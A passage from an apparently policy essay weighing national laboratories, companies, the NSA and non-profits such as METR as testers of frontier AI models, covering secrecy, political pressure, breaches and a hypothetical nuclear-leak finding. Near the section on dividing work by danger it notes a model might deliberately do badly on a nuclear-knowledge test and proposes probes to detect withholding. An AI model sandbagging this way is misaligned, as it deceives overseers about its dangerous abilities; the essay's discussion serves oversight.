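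The third argument is that government laboratories can sustain work for longer than companies. Gallo explains that an FFRDC's long relationship with its sponsor is supposed to help it keep experts and give independent advice. A laboratory could use the same secret test for ten years to compare every new model with the old ones. Companies reorganise much more often. For example, OpenAI disbanded its "superalignment" team in 2024, less than a year after announcing it.

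But a lasting mission also keeps people working on old problems. The laboratories have had enough computing power to study hidden goals in open-weight models, but have mostly studied other things. Hiring is another difficulty. In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists argues that an FFRDC can recruit from the same pools as industry. That is probably true for physicists and chemists, but advertised salaries suggest it is not true for interpretability researchers. Even if Congress gave a laboratory a new mission and the money for it, the laboratory would need several years to build a good team.

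### The case for companies

Companies have the models, the internal data and the specialists, and outsiders cannot see some of what they know. METR's assessment used benchmark scores from unreleased models, measurements taken during training, and the dates on which models became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Those dates matter because a company may use a model for months to help build its successor before the public hears of it, and may never release it. A laboratory that tests only the models a company submits before launch would miss this internal use.

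The company doesn't necessarily have to do the testing itself. METR learned a great deal with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Even Anthropic's own researchers had no consensus on how much of the speed-up in model improvement came from AI.

The company's defenders reply that it still controls access. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try the unreleased models itself. Companies will lead in practice as long as no law compels them to give access. This describes their bargaining power accurately, but it is a poor argument that they should have it.

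Speed is a better argument for company leadership. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. At that rate, models change as much during an 11-week assessment as they used to in 22 weeks. The Active Site biology trial took more than a year to set up and run, so a repeat would produce results for models that were two years out of date at the earlier rate of progress. A company can run automated tests on every version of a model as soon as that version exists.

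The pace is partly the companies' own choice, though. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the whole industry to slow down. Companies that can wait for their own safety work could also wait for work done elsewhere. But a company that waits alone loses ground to its competitors, so all of them would have to wait.

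A company's speed also matters less for some tests than for others. It can rerun a question-and-answer test overnight, but its staff can't judge an answer about warhead design, however fast they work. Testing on those questions is limited by the time of a few experts with security clearances, so a company that wants faster results should want the government to have more of them.

### Secret results

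Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the NSA's classified hacking tests are hard to trust because outsiders cannot see the findings. Hickok accepts that the secrecy has a reason, since a public benchmark would show adversaries which exploits the government can detect. But the executive order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. Hickok also sees no way for the public to get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Protect Democracy has sued to get the framework anyway. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, reported the suit alongside allegations that the secrecy could hide corruption.

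Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and car safety testing, which involve published criteria and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. The comparison works well for a test's rules but less well for its contents. Publishing how a car door fails in a crash helps people choose a safer car, but publishing the question that led a chatbot to reveal a detail about a weapon would help people who want to build weapons.

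Reviewers with security clearances can still check secret results. Los Alamos and Livermore have reviewed each other's warhead designs for decades, and they could do the same for tests of AI models. Outsiders can review a company's commercial secrets only if the company invites them.

The public would still have to take the laboratories' word that such a check took place, but METR's arrangement with Anthropic is a useful model for what they could disclose. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that the company had used its right to redact, stated which conclusions depended on the missing material, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The NNSA could similarly publish which models it red-teamed, how many experts took part, for how many days, and whether a second laboratory repeated the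 work, none of which would help anyone build a bomb.

### Political pressure

Most laboratory scientists work for contractors, so a president cannot simply dismiss one for an awkward finding. But the Energy Department sets the laboratories' budgets and decides whether to renew the contracts, which is enough to make a laboratory director cautious.

CAISI's recent history is not encouraging. According to Hickok, news broke within days of the June order that the administration had asked the centre to stop publishing reports on the models it assessed. Reuters relayed an account that the commerce secretary had already invited two White House officials to help manage it. The national laboratories are older and larger than CAISI, and their contracts protect them better, but they have not yet had to publish a finding about AI that a president disliked.

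Officials might press a national laboratory for a mild report on a company that supplies the government, or a harsh one on a company in a public quarrel with the president, as Anthropic was in 2026. Companies leading the work would also face political pressure, because they want government contracts and fear government bans.

The design of the tests could partly protect results from officials who want a different one. If a laboratory sets its questions and pass mark before it sees any answers, and gives the same test to models from several companies, an official would have to change a recorded score. That is much riskier than asking an expert to soften a paragraph. This protection is weaker for red teaming, where experts invent new questions as they go.

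### A department that promotes AI

The United States has faced a similar conflict before. From 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it put promotion ahead of safety, and in 1974 Congress split the commission, giving regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Energy Department later took over most of the rest, including the weapons laboratories.

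The Department of Energy now promotes AI with similar enthusiasm. Trump's 2025 tax and spending law gave it $150 million to bring laboratories and industry together on "transformational artificial intelligence models", according to CSIS. The law also calls for "self-improving" models, which would be trained on the laboratories' discoveries and then help design further experiments. The Genesis Mission relies on companies for computing and models on a scale the department could not easily replace. A laboratory that reported a serious fault in one of those models would be criticising a supplier, a partner and its own department's main programme.

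How much this matters depends on the type of danger. The NNSA has a strong reason to be strict about nuclear secrets, because a leaked design detail would be a failure at its most important job. If anything, it may see danger where there is little, because it is used to classifying information. The department has no comparable reason to be strict about deception or unreliable behaviour, and a mild finding would suit nearly everyone involved.

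Moving the work to another department may only recreate the conflict between testing AI and promoting it. The Federation of American Scientists wants a new FFRDC, the National AI Laboratory, to give the Commerce Department technical expertise in measuring and evaluating models. But it also wants the laboratory to help keep US companies "the trusted source for global AI solutions", which is a form of promotion. The lesson of 1974 is that testers and promoters need different bosses, and no agency with that independence exists yet for AI.

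### More ways in for spies

The CSIS analysis is mainly about a different risk, which is that an intruder looking for a company's unreleased model might also find something about nuclear weapons work. The most sensitive nuclear weapons systems run on closed networks, but much of the work around them does not. Companies and laboratories that build AI together need shared data stores, computing clusters and cloud tools, and these often sit in less restricted spaces.

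If government officials detect spies who only want commercial secrets near systems connected to the nuclear stockpile, they could mistake the intrusion for reconnaissance of the arsenal and retaliate more harshly than they otherwise would. CSIS thinks this risk may deter some attackers but make any attack that does happen more dangerous.

Better security at the laboratories would not be enough, because attackers would turn to weaker partners. Every partner that shares data through the American Science Cloud gives them another possible way in. Suppose each partner has a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year (an invented figure) and that breaches are independent. With *n* partners, the chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 3% for three partners, such as a laboratory, a company and the Commerce centre, and about 50% for the roughly 70 members of the Genesis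 Mission Consortium.

This is a better argument against sharing data widely than against testing models. A company that sends a model to a laboratory's closed network for red teaming gives attackers few new ways in, and the laboratory need not send much back. CSIS also sees real benefits in joint work, such as simulations that reveal problems in the stockpile early and systems that catch intruders in real time. It therefore recommends better security rather than separating the companies from the laboratories. It wants Congress to renew the law that protects companies when they share information about cyber threats, the government to treat frontier AI companies as critical infrastructure, and the Science Cloud to verify its members and keep the most sensitive data at the laboratories.

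Keeping the testing outside government wouldn't solve the problem either, because spies and thieves can target any evaluator. In an August security update, METR (2026) reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and spent a substantial amount of credit on public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an entry point that METR had accidentally left open. METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses. A small non-profit that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target, and it is less heavily guarded than Los Alamos.

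### Defence research centres as outside assessors

In October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a way to keep the government's expertise while adding an outside check. It objects that the director of the NSA would both help set the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decide which models meet it, with nobody outside qualified to catch mistakes. It therefore wants the Defense Department to appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) as third-party assessors. The candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses.

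The assessors would review developers' systems, and the agencies would still make the final decision. The government already buys cloud computing in roughly this way. Under the FedRAMP programme, outside assessors examine a service before an agency approves it. The extra step would take time and money, but the Federation considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff.

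The centres would be independent of AI companies, which is an improvement on vendors that the companies choose. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department sponsors them and also contains the NSA, whose judgement they would be checking. The Federation counts the centres' existing working relationships with the agencies as an advantage. Those relationships do make the work faster, but a centre that hopes for more work from the NSA has some reason not to embarrass it.

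The proposal also covers only hacking, because the order does. It would not address nuclear or biological risks, and the assessors' findings would presumably stay as secret as the benchmark. The other half of the proposal might do more for public trust. NIST would publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access to powerful models, so a company that was turned down could at least see the criteria.

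### METR inside Anthropic

Non-profits offer a check from outside both government and industry, and METR's work at Anthropic is the fullest example so far. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it studied whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI. It published its findings a week after its access ended, a speed few government laboratories could match.

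Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is a composite of many benchmarks:

| How METR measured the change | Rate compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
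| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. A reader with only these numbers could therefore believe either that almost nothing had changed or that the rate had nearly tripled. METR's confidence in a figure near two must come partly from evidence that Anthropic redacted, and so must its guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR calls the 80% guess very uncertain.

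Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. One of its founders, Sam McCandlish, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because if the evidence does show how to speed up AI research, publishing it could worsen the problem METR was measuring. But outsiders can't tell how much of the removed material could have that effect and how much was merely awkward for the company, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

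METR criticised Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The NNSA has not published anything as specific or as critical about any model it has tested.

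Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would disqualify people with such ties. METR is also small, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has there. Amodei compared evaluators like METR to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

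Anthropic has partly addressed these criticisms with sensible changes, though all of them are promises by the company being evaluated. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would get access like an employee's, and stated that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they assess. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the team has six members and the company cannot veto its conclusions. Anthropic also named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators, but no national laboratory.

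The most useful lesson for the laboratories is how much access matters. METR found out more about one company's unreleased models than any laboratory has published, without a clearance or a supercomputer, because Anthropic gave it access. A government team with the same access and a legal right to keep it would be a stronger check. Cotra's worry would still apply, because safety standards need evidence that many people can examine, and neither an official's private judgement nor a non-profit's provides that.

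### Dividing the work by danger

All this suggests that no single institution should lead on everything. The table shows one reasonable way to divide the work, with a different body to check each set of tests.

| Danger | Who should lead the tests | Who could check them |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | A weapons laboratory | A second weapons laboratory |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Laboratories for secret questions and bench experiments; CAISSI and companies for the rest | Outside scientists, some with clearances |
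| Hacking | The NSA for secret tests; companies for every new version | A defence research centre |
| Attacks on power grids and water plants | Laboratories with testbeds | Utilities and equipment makers |
| Deception and hidden goals | Companies | Evaluators inside the company; public institutes such as Britain's |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Non-profits or officials with full access | A second team with the same access |

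Parts of this arrangement already exist. The Energy and Commerce Departments divide their tests by type of threat, and other companies can supply some of the tools. FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) that in October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. A private firm can write good public questions, which lets the laboratories spend their time on the secret ones. The government should still check who owns the firm, since Meta, which builds its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

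Any such division has a weakness, because the dangers overlap. A model may hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly on a test of nuclear knowledge, and the physicists would record a reassuring score. To rule this out, someone has to examine the inside of the model during the test. But the experts in this are company employees who may not be allowed to see the questions, and most people with access to the questions lack the expertise.

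A company and a national laboratory could work together without sharing secrets. The company could give the laboratory a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal states and estimates whether the model is withholding information. The laboratory would run the model and the probe on its own closed machines and tell the company only how often the probe gave a warning. Los Alamos already runs OpenAI's models on Venado, so running the model this way is practical. Nobody appears to have tried adding a probe and reporting only its warning rate, and such probes still raise false alarms.

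### A dangerous finding in the department's own model

A hypothetical case shows where the arrangements differ most. Suppose dozens of Genesis Mission teams use a model that a company also sells to the public. Physicists at a weapons laboratory test the model, and in 3 of 200 attempts it correctly works out a secret detail of weapon design from public facts.

The company might call a rate of 1.5% negligible, but a user who tried 100 times would have a 78% chance (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰) of getting the right answer at least once. The user would then have to pick it out from 98 or 99 wrong ones without knowing the secret. That is hard if the wrong answers are all different, though a patient user would notice if the right one recurred. It is also hard if the model usually gives the same wrong answer, because the user would probably believe it. So the laboratory and the company could disagree in good faith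 about how serious the finding was, and the company would have to argue its side without seeing the answers.

Currently, the laboratory has to report what it finds to its sponsor, the Energy Department. The NNSA, which guards the secrets, and the under secretary for science, who runs the Genesis Mission, both answer to the energy secretary, who has to settle the conflict between them. The department may brief cleared officials at the Commerce Department, and it would presumably tell the company, in terms vague enough to be unclassified, that something was wrong.

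The secretary could keep using the model, and that might be right. A fusion researcher doesn't become dangerous just because the model contains information about warheads, and the department could move the work to closed machines. The harder decision is whether to press the supplier to change the version it sells to everyone else. That could damage a partnership, delay the mission's projects and embarrass a programme the president launched. No law lets the department order the change just because a model did badly in a test. The White House could apply pressure, as it did when Anthropic had to suspend access to a model earlier in 2026, but someone would have to tell it about the problem.

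The public would probably learn nothing about a nuclear finding. Hickok's list of missing safeguards concerns the hacking tests, so it doesn't show what the Energy Department must tell Congress about such a finding. But the only public directive requiring regular reports on such tests was Biden's, which is no longer in force, and even those reports were for the president.

The other arrangements would handle the case differently:

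| Who leads | Who is told | Who decides | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | Probably nobody, because its staff cannot recognise the secret | The company | Nothing, or that the model passed |
| The laboratory, as now | The energy secretary; others if the department chooses | The secretary for the department's own use; the company for the public version | Probably nothing |
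| The laboratory, with a defence research centre as assessor | The Energy and Defense Departments | The same people, with a second opinion | Probably nothing |
| A non-profit inside the company | Only what the company learns from the government | The company | Perhaps that a problem existed and how fast the company acted |
| Each danger's own tester, with fixed duties to report | The department, CAISSI, the company and cleared members of Congress | An official outside the Genesis Mission, by a deadline | A short notice after the repair |

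Company leadership does worst here because nobody would make the finding. The defence assessor helps with the technical dispute because its experts have no stake in the Genesis Mission, but some of them would need further clearance to see Restricted Data. A non-profit could not judge the secret, but unlike the laboratory, it could see what the company did after the warning.

The last row needs the most new rules, though none is unusual. A second weapons laboratory would repeat the test within, say, two weeks. An official with no responsibility for the Genesis Mission would then decide what to ask of the company, and the evaluators inside the company would confirm that it had complied. Software companies already handle security flaws similarly, keeping a flaw secret while they repair it and then announcing it. The notice would need to name only the model, the general kind of danger, and the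 dates of the finding and the repair.

This procedure would fail at the last step for an open-weight model. The developer could fix the next version, but people would keep using copies of the old one, and they could learn from a notice which copies to keep. The government would therefore have good reason to stay silent about that model for years. It could still publish a yearly count of such findings, without names, because the public would otherwise have no way to know whether there had been any.
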